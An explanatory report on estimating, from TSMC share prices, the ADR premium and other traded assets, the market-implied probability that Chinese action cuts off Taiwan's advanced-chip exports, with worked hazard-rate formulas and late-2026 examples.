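# What Market Prices Imply About the Risk of a Taiwan Disruption to AI Compute

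## Taiwan's role in AI chips and how prices carry probabilities

A market-implied estimate of Taiwan risk is a probability calculated from the prices of shares, options, insurance and other traded contracts. Here, it is the probability that Chinese action will cut off Taiwan's exports of advanced computer chips. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies depend on these exports because they train and run their systems on specialised processors, and plants in Taiwan make or finish most of the leading ones. China's government regards self-governing Taiwan as one of its provinces and has not ruled out taking it by force.

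A "disruption" here means the loss of most of Taiwan's advanced-chip exports for at least three months because of Chinese action against the island. No exchange lists a contract on that event, but investors hold many assets that would lose value if it happened, and they reprice those assets every trading day with their own money at stake. Prices are therefore a useful check on expert forecasts, which are few and rarely change. Prices are still hard to interpret, because each one also reflects profits, interest rates, fear and contract terms.

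### From a chip design to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the enormous number of multiplications that AI models need. Nvidia dominates the market, with a share of about 86% according to Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of concentration along the AI supply chain. Google, AMD and Amazon also design accelerators, and all four companies are American. Taiwan had an estimated 18.7% of the world's chip-design business in 2025, counting chips of every kind. That estimate comes from the island's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) and appears in Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a government publication by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. A blockade of Taiwan would not stop engineers in California from designing chips.

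Turning a design into a working accelerator takes three physical inputs, which Epoch AI tracks (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the two.

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, makes the logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of fabrication at the most advanced nodes, the 3- to 5-nanometre generations of manufacturing process that today's accelerators use. That estimate includes TSMC's plants outside Taiwan, but Tung reports that in late 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity, and a still larger share of its advanced output, was in Taiwan. Multiplying the two shares puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge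 fabrication between 81% and 90% at the end of 2025. Writers often cite an older figure of 92%, which Akimitsu lists among market figures for 2025 but credits to Khan and colleagues, who published in 2021.

Some estimates are lower, mostly because they include older types of chip. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated that in 2023 Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and finer, and nearly 80% at 7 nanometres and finer, as reported in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. Tung cites an ITRI projection of 61% at 6 nanometres and finer in 2029, and an official estimate that TSMC will still have about 85% of its own advanced capacity in Taiwan in 2030. Both forecasts are based on construction plans and predate TSMC's decision to raise its planned American investment to $265 billion, described in the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures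 an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

Memory depends on Taiwan much less. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron are the three makers of HBM. Micron treats Taiwan as a core base for its HBM production, and TSMC makes some of the logic dies under the memory stacks. Akimitsu's concentration index for this market is 4,174, with the largest firm at 57%. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so the other two firms must each have a little over a fifth. Micron's share is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of the world's HBM made in Taiwan.

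The dependence is heaviest in packaging. Accelerators need a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does about 90% of this work, according to Akimitsu's figures for 2025, and all seven of its advanced-packaging sites were in Taiwan as of December 2025, according to Tung's list of its plants. (ITRI's much lower figure of 48.1% for Taiwan's share of packaging and testing again covers every kind of chip.) TSMC has produced 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024, but many of them still go to Asia for packaging, according to TrendForce. TSMC plans to have its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona by 2029.

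A second reason to watch packaging is that the four big American chip designers would have almost no one to outbid in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If logic wafers ran short, they could outbid phone and laptop makers.

Finished accelerators then go into servers. Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* attributes over 90% of AI servers to Taiwan, but the companies it names, including Foxconn and Quanta, also assemble abroad, so this share probably reflects where the companies are based more than where they build the servers. Some of the assembly happens in Mexico, whose imports from Taiwan rose 146.4% in the year to June 2026 and which sent 93.9% of its server exports to the United States, according to S&P Global (2026). The United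 States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Accelerators already running there would keep running through a conflict over Taiwan, but new ones would stop arriving.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

In a quarantine, Chinese law-enforcement agencies take control of shipping to and from Taiwan. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a version in which the coast guard leads and Beijing demonstrates control over traffic without sealing the island off. CSIS considers this more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. The pretext could be an alleged arms transfer or a biological threat, as in *Quarantine*, a scenario from the Australian institute ASPI in which Beijing insists on inspecting every shipment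 in and out.

A quarantine might have little effect on chips at first, because they are light and expensive and travel by air. Wccftech's *TSMC Arizona Chips Are Reportedly Being Flown Back to Taiwan for Packaging* describes a surge in air-freight demand at Taiwan's Eva Air from this trade, which inspections at sea would not affect. But ASPI points out that Taiwan imports most of its fuel. Chip plants need electricity around the clock, so a long quarantine that held up tankers could cut output even if every airport stayed open. A quarantine that let fuel through would probably not amount to a disruption.

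A blockade, meaning a military closure of sea and air routes, would keep finished chips from leaving Taiwan and fuel, chemicals and Arizona wafers from arriving. China might not have to stop many ships to achieve this. The Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes "Law Enforcement" East of Taiwan* (2026) argues that merely declaring no-sail zones could deter much of the commercial traffic, and that rising insurance rates would add to the incentive to stay away. Whether a blockade becomes a disruption depends largely on how long it lasts. A three-week closure followed by a settlement would badly frighten investors but would not meet the definition of a disruption.

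An invasion means a landing on Taiwan's main island. Exports would almost certainly stop from the first day. Fighting could also damage the plants and displace the engineers who run them, so even a failed landing might lead to years of lost output.

How quickly shipments fall also depends on the type of disruption. Epoch AI places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging about eight weeks before. If a fuel shortage shut down only the wafer plants, shipments would continue for some months from work already in progress, whereas airport closures would stop them immediately.

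In its summer 2026 note *Taiwan*, the consultancy Continuum Economics raised its estimate of the chance of a full quarantine in 2027–28 from 10–15% to 20% and kept blockade and invasion at 5–10%. Its full quarantine scenario combines inspections, boardings, searches and seizures, but it might apply to only one of Taiwan's islands, which could leave chip exports untouched.

Continuum regards a quarantine as an alternative to invasion. The Institute for the Study of War sees the current patrols as groundwork that would make a later quarantine or blockade more sudden and more effective. Interpreting prices requires choosing between these views, at least provisionally. If Continuum is right, a fall in Taiwanese shares after a coast guard boarding is weak evidence about an invasion. But Continuum also expects investors to demand a risk premium, or extra return for bearing risk, because they would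 fear that partial measures could lead to a full quarantine and then to war.

### The coast guard patrols of 2026

On 28 May 2026 Japan and the Philippines agreed to negotiate a sea boundary east of Taiwan, in waters that China claims because it claims Taiwan. On 1 June two Chinese coast guard cutters began patrolling there, as far as 200 nautical miles out. Another pair replaced them on 4 July, and a third pair appears to have followed on 4 August. According to the Institute for the Study of War, China's coast guard had never before patrolled continuously east of Taiwan.

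From 6 to 10 June, four ships from China's transport ministry joined the cutters. Their crews radioed at least three foreign cargo vessels to ask their identity, origin and destination. Chinese state media claimed 198 checks in all, though it was unclear what "inspected" meant, according to a Bloomberg report, gCaptain's *China Mounts Fresh Campaign to Encircle Taiwan With Patrols* (2026). The waters east of Taiwan matter to a blockade because ships carrying oil, gas, iron ore and farm products made 527 transits through them in June, against 420 through the Taiwan Strait, according to the same report.

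Chinese pressure on Taiwan has shifted from the air force to the coast guard. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts 12 incursions by Chinese government vessels in October, tying June for the highest monthly total of the year, and 66 since January. Detections of official ships around Taiwan reached 165 in October, whereas no month from January to May exceeded 46. Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell to 2,264 from January to October, about half the number in the same period of 2025, so someone tracking only flights would conclude that tension was easing.

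China's coast guard carried out its latest patrol east of Taiwan on 30 November, two days after local elections in which Taiwan's ruling party made large gains. In Xinhua's *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island* (2026), a coast guard spokesperson called the patrol routine and said that a task group had been strengthening control over the area since the start of the month. According to gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026), China had by then publicised at least seven such patrols since June, and Taiwanese officials believe that it is practising for a blockade.

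These actions still fall short of a quarantine. Taiwan's coast guard placed one of the two Chinese ships 53 nautical miles east of Orchid Island and the other 186 nautical miles east of Green Island. The Institute for the Study of War expects that Chinese ships would have to operate within 24 nautical miles of the coast to intercept traffic bound for Taiwanese ports. Questioning ships by radio in the open sea does not hold up chip exports, but it may well move prices.

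### How a price carries a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if China blockades Taiwan by the end of next year and nothing otherwise, and it trades at six cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% expects an average payout of ten cents and has reason to buy, while someone who thinks it is 2% has reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so a price of six cents implies a probability of 6%, ignoring the interest lost while waiting for the payout.

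That 6% is the risk-neutral probability, *q*. It would equal the real-world probability, *p*, if investors cared only about average payoffs, but most do not. A homeowner pays more for fire insurance than fires cost on average, because the money comes when the house has burned down. Investors will likewise pay extra for a payout during a war over Taiwan, when most portfolios would have fallen. For an event of this kind, *q* is therefore normally higher than *p*, by an amount that depends on the asset. Someone forecasting AI progress needs *p*, although the price of protection is based on *q*. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 6% forecasts come true about 6% of the time, would state *p*.

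Prices also cover different periods, perhaps three months for an option and five years for a bond contract. A hazard rate, *h*, puts them on one scale. It is the yearly rate at which an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. With a hazard rate of 1%, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.99, and the chance of getting through five is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.951. The probability that the event happens within five years is the remainder, 4.9%. In general, for *T* years:

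probability over *T* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

*h* = 1 − (1 − probability over *T* years)^(1/*T*)

Finance textbooks usually use the continuous form, 1 − e^(−*hT*), which also gives 4.9% here. Adding up the annual rates overstates the total, though only slightly when the rate is low. At 10% a year, the risk over five years is 41%, not 50%. Continuum's 20% probability of a quarantine over two years is equivalent to 10.6% a year. The formula assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful here because Continuum itself calls Taiwan's January 2028 elections a pivotal date.

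One can estimate the probability of a disruption by multiplying each scenario's probability by the chance that it would stop most chip exports for three months, then adding the results. If, purely for illustration, one in ten quarantines and nine in ten blockades or invasions would do so, Continuum's 20% for a quarantine contributes 2 percentage points, and 7.5%, the midpoint of its range for blockade and invasion, contributes 6.75. If the scenarios do not overlap, the total is 8.75% over two years, or about 4.5% a year. Most of it comes from blockade and invasion, even though they are less likely than a quarantine.

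Few assets pay a neat dollar. A share in a Taiwanese company has some value *V* without any risk of conflict, and a disruption would destroy a fraction *L* of it, the loss given disruption. Weighting the two outcomes by their risk-neutral probabilities gives the price:

price = (1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × (1 − *L*) × *V* = *V* × (1 − *q* × *L*)

The gap between *V* and the price is the Taiwan discount. As a fraction of *V*, it equals *q* × *L*, probability times loss. Most attempts to read war risk from share prices rely on this rule, but the price alone cannot separate probability from loss. A hypothetical share that trades 6% below its conflict-free value fits a 10% probability of losing 60% and a 20% probability of losing 30% equally well. Nobody can observe *V* either, because TSMC has no equivalent in a place that China does not claim.

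### What each asset pays on

The other difficulty is the event itself. None of the available assets pays on "AI compute is disrupted".

| Asset | What it pays on or moves with | How that differs from a disruption |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC shares | The company's future profits, and shareholders' ability to collect them | They also fall in an AI slump. Sanctions or a seizure could ruin foreign holders while the plants kept running. |
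| Put options, rights to sell an asset at a fixed price | A fall in the asset's price below the fixed price before the option expires | The cause of the fall is irrelevant, and a disruption after the expiry date pays nothing. |
| Credit default swaps, contracts that pay if a named borrower defaults | A default by that government or company | A government can go on paying its debts after exports stop. |
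| War-risk insurance on ships and cargo | Damage to the insured property, or its seizure | One stray missile can lead to a claim. Ships that stay in port make none. |
| Prediction-market contracts | Whatever event the contract's rules define, by a stated deadline | A blockade may not count as an invasion, while a landing on a small outlying island might. |

In a four-month blockade with no landing, shipments of new accelerators from Taiwan would stop, TSMC's shares would collapse, and put options on them would pay out heavily. But a prediction-market contract on an invasion would expire worthless. Holders of credit default swaps on Taiwan's government might receive nothing, and marine insurers could face few claims if shipowners had kept their vessels away. A crash in AI spending could make the same put options pay out even if China took no action and every chip left Taiwan on schedule.

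## Reading the discount in TSMC's share price

TSMC's shares are the natural asset to start with because investors trade them heavily, both in Taipei and in New York, where they trade as American depositary receipts (ADRs), each representing five Taipei shares. To estimate a hazard rate from the price, an analyst chooses a benchmark for the conflict-free value *V*, measures how far the actual price falls below it, and calculates how high the yearly risk must be to justify the shortfall. The last step is simple algebra, but choosing the benchmark is mostly guesswork. In late 2026, an analyst using a reasonable-looking benchmark would have mistaken trouble at Nvidia for a war scare.

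### From a discount to a hazard rate

The rule given earlier, price = *V* × (1 − *q* × *L*), covers a single period. But a share has no expiry date, so its price reflects the risk of a disruption in every future year.

Suppose that TSMC will earn cash *D* for its shareholders over the next year, that this cash grows at a yearly rate *g*, and that investors require a yearly return *r*. Without any risk of conflict, the shares are worth

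*V* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

With *r* at 8% and *g* at 4%, each dollar of next year's cash supports $25 of value. Now add a hazard rate *h* for an event that can happen only once and that cuts the value of the shares to (1 − *L*) × *V*. The return that investors require on the actual price *P* must equal the cash they receive, plus growth, minus the loss they expect from the event:

*rP* = *D* + *gP* − *h* × [*P* − (1 − *L*) × *V*]

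Write *d* for the Taiwan discount as a fraction of *V*, so that *P* = (1 − *d*) × *V*. Substituting this and *D* = (*r* − *g*) × *V*, then dividing through by *V*, leaves *d* × (*r* − *g* + *h*) = *h* × *L*, and therefore

*h* = *d* × (*r* − *g*) / (*L* − *d*)

As an illustration, if *r* − *g* is 4% and a disruption destroys 80% of the value, a 15% discount implies a disruption rate of 0.15 × 0.04 / 0.65, or 0.9% a year, which is a probability of about 4.5% over five years. A 30% discount implies 2.4% a year, or about 11% over five years. Both rates are risk-neutral because they are inferred from a price.

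A yearly risk below 1% can take 15% off a share price because the shareholder bears the risk for decades. In the one-period rule, *q* would be *h* / (*r* − *g* + *h*), or 19%. This is roughly the chance that the event ever happens, with distant years counting for less. Multiplying 19% by a loss of 80% gives the 15% discount.

The implied probability of a disruption depends as much on the assumed loss as on the discount. If a disruption would destroy only half of TSMC's value, perhaps because the plants survive a blockade intact, the same 15% discount implies a 1.7% chance of disruption a year instead of 0.9%.

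| Loss given disruption (*L*) | *h* with a 15% discount | *h* with a 30% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| 20% | 12.0% | no solution |

Every row in a column is consistent with the same share price, so separating *h* from *L* requires other evidence, such as price moves on days with news about Taiwan. The last cell is empty because a discount cannot be larger than the loss that causes it.

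The 4% figure for *r* − *g* has some support. NYU Stern's *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of valuation slides, puts shareholders' required return from the average American company at about 8% in November 2025, and long-run growth at 4%. The slides use a required return of 9% for Nvidia because it is riskier. If 9% is also right for TSMC, the 15% discount implies 1.2% a year.

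TSMC is growing much faster than 4%, but accounting for this barely changes the estimated hazard rate. Assuming five years of 15% growth before growth slows to 4% lowers the rate only from 0.92% to 0.88%.

The assumption that the annual risk stays constant matters far more. If the risk lasted ten years and then vanished, it would have to be about 2.6% a year to justify the same 15% discount, and the chance of a disruption in the next five years would be about 12% rather than 4.5%. This is a problem for AI forecasters, who care most about the next few years, because they can't tell from a share price when investors expect a disruption.

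### Damodaran's two valuations

The formula is a version of a method that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, recommends for valuing companies at risk of a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Damodaran (2024) values the company twice, once assuming the catastrophe never happens and once assuming it does, and weights the two values by their probabilities. If the company would not survive, he replaces the second value with what its assets would fetch in liquidation. Reading a market price means running this calculation backwards, starting with the price and solving for the probability of the catastrophe.

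Damodaran argues that two common ways of allowing for a catastrophe, raising the discount rate and knocking an arbitrary percentage off the value, will "almost never work", because discount rates suit the ordinary ups and downs of a going concern better than the chance of ruin. However, a war over Taiwan would threaten a whole market, and investors cannot diversify such a risk away. They therefore demand a higher return on every asset it affects, which raises *r* in both valuations.

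This makes it easy to count the danger twice. Many analysts add a country premium to *r*. Damodaran (2025), in *Politics, Economics and Business!*, derives such premiums from the extra interest or insurance cost on a government's debt. If the premium already includes some war risk, it lowers *V*, which makes both the measured discount and the hazard rate too small. The discount rate for a conflict-free benchmark therefore needs to exclude war risk.

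Damodaran also doubts that markets price catastrophes consistently. People ignore a remote threat and panic at an imminent one, so an endangered company's shares tend to be overpriced while the danger looks distant and underpriced once it looks close. If this is right, the formula gives too low a rate in quiet years and too high a rate during a scare. In an interview that NDTV reported in May 2026, Damodaran said that investors clearly didn't expect a war over Taiwan, because otherwise prices all over the world would look very different. That is good evidence against investors thinking war is likely, but much weaker evidence against their putting the risk at 1% a year, since they could believe that without selling their shares.

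### Finding a benchmark

One common benchmark is a similar company outside Taiwan. In 2025 TSMC traded at 17 times forward earnings (the profit per share that analysts expected over the following year), while Texas Instruments traded at over 30 times. O'Malley and Mahncke's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Intrinsic Value* suggests that Taiwan's political risk may explain the gap. If the whole gap reflects that risk, the discount is at least 43%, and with an 80% loss the formula gives 4.7% a year. This is close to the 4.5% worked out earlier from Continuum's scenarios only by coincidence. Texas Instruments mainly makes analogue chips for cars and factories, and there is no particular reason to expect TSMC to trade at the same multiple if it were located outside Taiwan.

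Nvidia's business is closer to TSMC's, but Nvidia depends on TSMC for its chips, so its shares should also carry a Taiwan discount. If the true hazard rate is 0.92% a year and a disruption would destroy 80% of TSMC's value and 40% of Nvidia's, the two discounts are 15% and 7.5%, and TSMC's discount relative to Nvidia is only 8.1%. The formula then gives a hazard rate of 0.45% a year, about half the true rate.

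ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines for advanced chips, has the same problem. TSMC is its most important customer and reportedly ordered 70 of its most advanced machines in 2024 and 2025 (O'Malley and Mahncke). Fortune (2023) found that, of five key TSMC suppliers, only ASML mentioned scenario planning for geopolitical risks in its financial statements.

Comparing TSMC with a rival can instead make its discount look too large, because the rival's share price may include the orders investors expect it to win if TSMC stops shipping. Samsung, which also runs an advanced foundry, would be the obvious peer and might win such orders, but O'Malley and Mahncke point out that its foundry is part of a conglomerate and has no separate share price. Something similar happened in August 2022, when an American politician's visit to Taipei raised tensions and Chinese chip stocks rose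 while Taiwanese ones fell. Phelix Lee, a Morningstar analyst interviewed in *TSMC Sinks As Taiwan Strait Tensions Escalate* (Lin, 2022), explained that a military incursion would push orders from Taiwan to China. But a war would also hurt Samsung. *No place to hide from any China-Taiwan conflict, investors say* (Metrobank Wealth Insights) reports that investors doubt any market would be safe, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

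A second possible benchmark is TSMC's own past multiple, which avoids comparing different businesses. But China has claimed Taiwan for as long as TSMC has existed, so past prices also contain a Taiwan discount, and at best the comparison shows whether that discount has grown. The result also depends on which earnings the multiple uses. In mid-2026 TSMC traded at about 18 times forward earnings, almost exactly its recent average, according to a sample report that an AI system wrote for *FinanceHarness* (2026). At around the same time it traded at 31 times its past year's earnings, against a five-year average of 24, according to AllMind AI's *Are Rising Geopolitical Tensions a Reason to Sell Taiwan Semiconductor Stock?*. That is a 29% premium instead of a discount, so the formula returns a negative hazard rate, which is meaningless. The multiple of past earnings was high because profits were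 growing fast and investors were paying for next year's.

That leaves analysts' estimates of what TSMC's future cash is worth, which have the advantage that an analyst can state whether they allow for a war. Lee told Lin that Morningstar's base case for TSMC assumed no military incursion, so its fair value was a no-conflict benchmark. But any error in the valuation also becomes an error in the discount. Students at the University of Iowa (2024) valued TSMC in three ways in the autumn of 2024, when the ADRs cost $186.01. A cash-flow model gave $231.30 (a Taiwan discount of 20%), a comparison of earnings multiples gave $215.69 (14%), and a dividend model gave $137.34 (minus 35%).

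Small changes in *r* can cause differences of this size. With growth at 4%, raising *r* from 8% to 9% lowers *V* by 20%, more than the 15% discount in the worked example. The Iowa students used an *r* of 12.64%.

O'Malley and Mahncke chose 8% and valued an ADR at about $250 in 2025, assuming that revenue would grow by about 18% a year and that an investor could sell after five years at 24 times earnings. They then reduced this value for various yearly chances of a total loss, compounded over the five years. A 2% yearly chance leaves a 90.4% probability of avoiding that loss for all five years, which lowers the value to $226, a discount of just under 10%. The perpetual formula gives a discount of 33% for the same risk because it also counts the danger after year five, which should reduce what a buyer would pay then. The multiple of 24, which O'Malley and Mahncke call a significant discount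 to peers, may already allow for some of that later danger, though nobody can tell how much.

Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, sold a stake of about $5 billion in TSMC within months of buying it. Buffett praised TSMC at Berkshire's 2023 shareholder meeting but added, "I don't like its location." The sale shows that one very large investor disliked the risk at the price on offer. Investors sometimes cite it as a market signal about war, but it doesn't provide an estimate of *h*. By 2025 the shares had more than doubled.

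### What the formula would have inferred in late 2026

In early December 2026 TSMC traded at 15.8 times forward earnings, against a three-year average of 18.5, according to China Money Network (2026). Taking the average as the no-conflict benchmark gives a discount of 14.6%. With *r* − *g* at 4% and an 80% loss in a conflict, the formula gives a hazard rate of 0.9% a year, or a 4.4% chance of conflict over five years. With a 50% loss, the hazard rate is 1.6% a year. A more careful analyst would assume that the average already contained a conflict discount. If that discount were 15%, applying the new discount on top of it would raise the hazard rate from 0.9% to 2.1%, again with an 80% loss.

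The Chinese coast guard patrols that autumn would have made this convincing. But the market fell for other reasons.

On 6 November TSMC fell by as much as 9.8% in Taipei before closing down 4.7%. A South Korean news report, *떨어지는 반도체주엔 날개가 없다"…TSMC·창신메모리도 '곡소리'* (김, 2026), attributes the sell-off to investors' fear that Democrats would restrict data-centre construction after their victory in the American midterm elections. Nvidia had lost 9.3% and AMD 17.3% in New York the night before, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia fell 10%. TSMC closed with a smaller loss than any of these, which would be unlikely if investors had been reacting to a threat to Taiwan.

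The worst losses came two weeks later. Taiwan's main share index fell 17.5% in the week to 20 November, and TSMC closed that day at NT$2,000, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan stocks record third-largest single-day decline* (2026). AktienCheck's *TSMC Aktie* (2026) calls it the Taiwanese market's worst week in more than 30 years and reports that the ADRs lost about 20%. Turmoil at Nvidia and new American restrictions on chip exports had made investors doubt the AI boom and TSMC's largest source of orders. TSMC's current business was doing very well. *Taiwan Semiconductor Booked a Record NT$587 Billion Month* (Phillips, 2026) noted on 16 November that the ADRs had fallen 9.7% in three trading days, just after the company announced its highest monthly revenue ever.

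The multiple fell because analysts' forecasts of TSMC's earnings rose faster than its share price. The forecasts had nearly doubled over the past year. China Money Network reports that TSMC's Taipei shares were still up about 50% in 2026. If investors expected profits 15% below the forecasts, because of lost Nvidia orders or export controls, they were paying the usual 18.5 times the earnings they expected, and there was no new discount.

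Interest rates could also explain the discount. A rise in *r* − *g* from 4% to 4.7% would lower the multiple by the same amount. On 25 November, markets put the chance of an American rate increase in December at about 98%, according to *輝達跌8% 台積電ADR挫近7%* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Yam News.

Fear of war may still have contributed. China Money Network quotes Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, who thought investors might be worrying about both export restrictions and a blockade. But the formula assigns the whole 14.6% to the blockade.

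Fund managers faced the same question in 2022, when TSMC fell 47% in dollar terms. Leverenz and Lin (2022) attributed much of the fall to the chip industry's usual cycle and some of it to a "Taiwan discount" they considered unwarranted. Putting the full 47% into the formula would have given 5.7% a year.

### The ADR premium

Comparing the price of TSMC's American depositary receipts (ADRs) with that of its Taipei shares seems to avoid the benchmark problem, because both represent the same company. The ADR premium was above 20% earlier in 2026 and about 9% in December, according to both China Money Network and the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *投資者加速撤離台積電 興趣降至20年低*. The premium does not necessarily measure what investors will pay to own TSMC somewhere safer than Taipei.

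A TSMC ADR is a claim on the same company as a Taipei share. If missiles destroyed the plants, holders in New York and Taipei would lose the same future profits, so both prices would fall by the same proportion and the ADR's premium over the Taipei shares would not change. War risk can affect the premium only if one group of holders would lose more than the other, for instance because the Taipei exchange closed or a new government seized local accounts. If Taipei shareholders would lose 80% and ADR holders 75%, the difference would justify a premium of about 1% at the 0.9% hazard rate from the worked example. Even if ADR holders would lose nothing, the premium would be under 18%, less than the actual premium in early 2026.

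More ordinary explanations fit better. For years, TSMC's ADRs have often traded at least 20% above its Taipei shares, and *US-Listing SK Hynix und der Vergleich mit TSMC* (2026) cites easier trading in the United States as one reason. Traders would normally narrow the gap by buying Taipei shares, converting them into ADRs and selling those, but Taiwan limits the creation of new ADRs, so the gap can persist. SK Hynix, whose home market is South Korea, also had an unusually large ADR premium in July 2026, according to finanzen.ch's *ADR-Aufschlag bei der SK hynix-Aktie erreicht ungewöhnliche Dimensionen* (2026).

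Daily figures show that the premium can move without much news about Taiwan. On 23 November an ADR cost $368.28 in New York. *台積電ADR溢價19% 明天台股開盤怎麼* (羅, 2026), another Yam News report, converts this to NT$2,417 a share by dividing by five and applying an exchange rate of NT$32.811 to the dollar. The Taipei shares had closed at NT$2,030, so the premium was 19%. The table applies the same exchange rate to prices from 羅, 林 and Xinhua for the surrounding days.

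| Date in November 2026 | Taipei close | ADR price | ADR premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | NT$2,000 | $318.72 at the close (worked back from the next session's 15.55% rise) | 4.6% |
| 23 | NT$2,030 | $368.28 during trading | 19.0% |
| 24 | NT$2,230 | $349.66 at the close | 2.9% |
| 25 | NT$2,150 | $325.55 during trading | −0.6% |

The jump on 23 November came from an announcement that Nvidia's founder would return as its chief executive. Nvidia published it at 9:55 p.m. Taiwan time, after the Taipei exchange had closed and shortly before New York opened. The ADRs reacted at once, but the Taipei shares could not trade until morning. By the next evening most of the premium had gone. A single day's reading can therefore reflect little more than what happened while one of the exchanges was closed.

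Over longer periods, the premium follows demand from Taiwanese and foreign investors. In 2026 Taiwanese savers bought TSMC heavily, with help from a state fund and limits on short selling, while foreigners sold. Foreigners sold more than $45 billion of Taiwanese shares from the start of October to early November, according to 김. By December they owned about 68% of TSMC, their lowest stake since 2005.

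Some emerging-market funds may have held less TSMC than their benchmark because they feared a war, but many did so because of investment limits. TSMC makes up more than 15% of that benchmark, the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, and many actively managed funds are not allowed to put more than 10% of their money into one company. A war scare could raise the premium of TSMC's ADRs over its Taipei shares if foreign investors moved from the Taipei shares into ADRs, or lower it if they sold their ADRs and left the stock.

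*The Offshore Premium and Geopolitical Risk* (Feng, 2026), a senior thesis at Claremont McKenna College, tests how the premium responds to political shocks. Only the abstract is public. Feng treats the premium as a direct measure of how foreigners price Taiwan's geopolitical exposure. The thesis uses weekly premiums from June 2020 to December 2025 for six Taiwanese companies' ADRs in New York and for three similar listings in London. Feng used a regression to estimate how much three events moved these premiums, controlling for fixed differences between companies and four other factors that changed over time.

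| Event | Change in New York premium | Change in London premium |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | +1.66 points | +13.28 points |
| Chinese military exercises around Taiwan, May 2024 | +1.40 points | −11.89 points |
| American tariff announcement, April 2025 | not statistically significant | −6.97 points |

Feng's explanation is that New York investors see Taiwanese companies as part of the American technology supply chain, while London investors group them with mainland Chinese ones. This is plausible, but three listings and one event of each kind are too few to establish it, especially in an abstract that does not report margins of error. The results also conflict with Feng's starting point. When Chinese forces surrounded the island, the premium rose in one city and fell in the other, so at least one of the two premiums reflected something besides the danger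 to Taiwan. The exercises added 1.4 percentage points to the New York premium, while the news about Nvidia's chief executive added 14 in a day.

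## Using price moves on news days to separate the chance of conflict from its cost

Comparing how two prices react to the same news can sometimes separate the chance of a conflict from its cost, which a share price alone cannot do. Suppose a contract on a Chinese blockade rises from 5 cents on the dollar to 15, and an asset falls by 3% on the same news. If that 10-point rise in probability lowered the asset's price by 3%, going from no chance of a blockade to certainty would lower it by about 30%.

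This follows from the one-period rule, price = *V* × (1 − *q* × *L*). If the news changes *q* and leaves *V* and *L* alone, then to a close approximation

*L* = −(percentage change in the asset's price) / (change in *q*)

The conflict-free value *V* no longer appears in the equation, so this step needs no benchmark. An analyst with an estimate of *L* can tell which row of the hazard-rate table in the previous section applies to a measured discount.

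The calculation fails if other news moved the asset at the same time, or if the news changed the expected damage as well as the probability. It also fails if the two prices cover different periods, as a share and a one-year contract do. In the earlier example, the hazard rate is 0.9%, the loss is 80% and the discount is 15%. If news doubles the hazard rate permanently, the shares fall by 12%, but a one-year contract rises by only 0.9 points. Dividing the fall in the shares by the rise in the contract gives an impossible loss of about 1,300%. If the news doubles the hazard rate for the next year only, the shares fall by 0.7% and the estimated loss is 76%, close to the 80% in the example.

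### The Saddam Security

In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) applied this method to the Iraq war before it began. They treated the price of a contract they called the Saddam Security as the probability of war. The contract paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a set date, and versions with different dates began trading on Tradesports, an Irish betting exchange, in September 2002. Between late September and early February, the price of the June 2003 contract ranged from 37% to 80% of the payout.

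Traders had exchanged only $78,351 in the June contract since it opened. Even so, its price had a correlation of 0.88 with the odds of invasion that *Slate* columnist William Saletan published each weekday. Saletan did not know that the betting existed. The price also responded sensibly to major news, and its past movements offered no simple way to make money.

Leigh and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how much oil and American shares moved with the contract. Unrest in Venezuela was disrupting oil supply at the same time, so they controlled for it in the oil regression by including the yield on the Venezuelan state oil company's bonds. The table scales their estimates up to a rise in the probability of war from zero to 100%.

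| Period over which they measured changes | Oil price per barrel | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|
| One day | +$5.38 | −3.5% (not statistically significant) |
| One day, allowing the contract two more days to react | +$10.01 | −10.9% (not statistically significant) |
| Five days | +$11.24 | −14.5% |
| Ten days | +$10.49 | −19.7% |
| Twenty days | +$13.09 | −18.5% |

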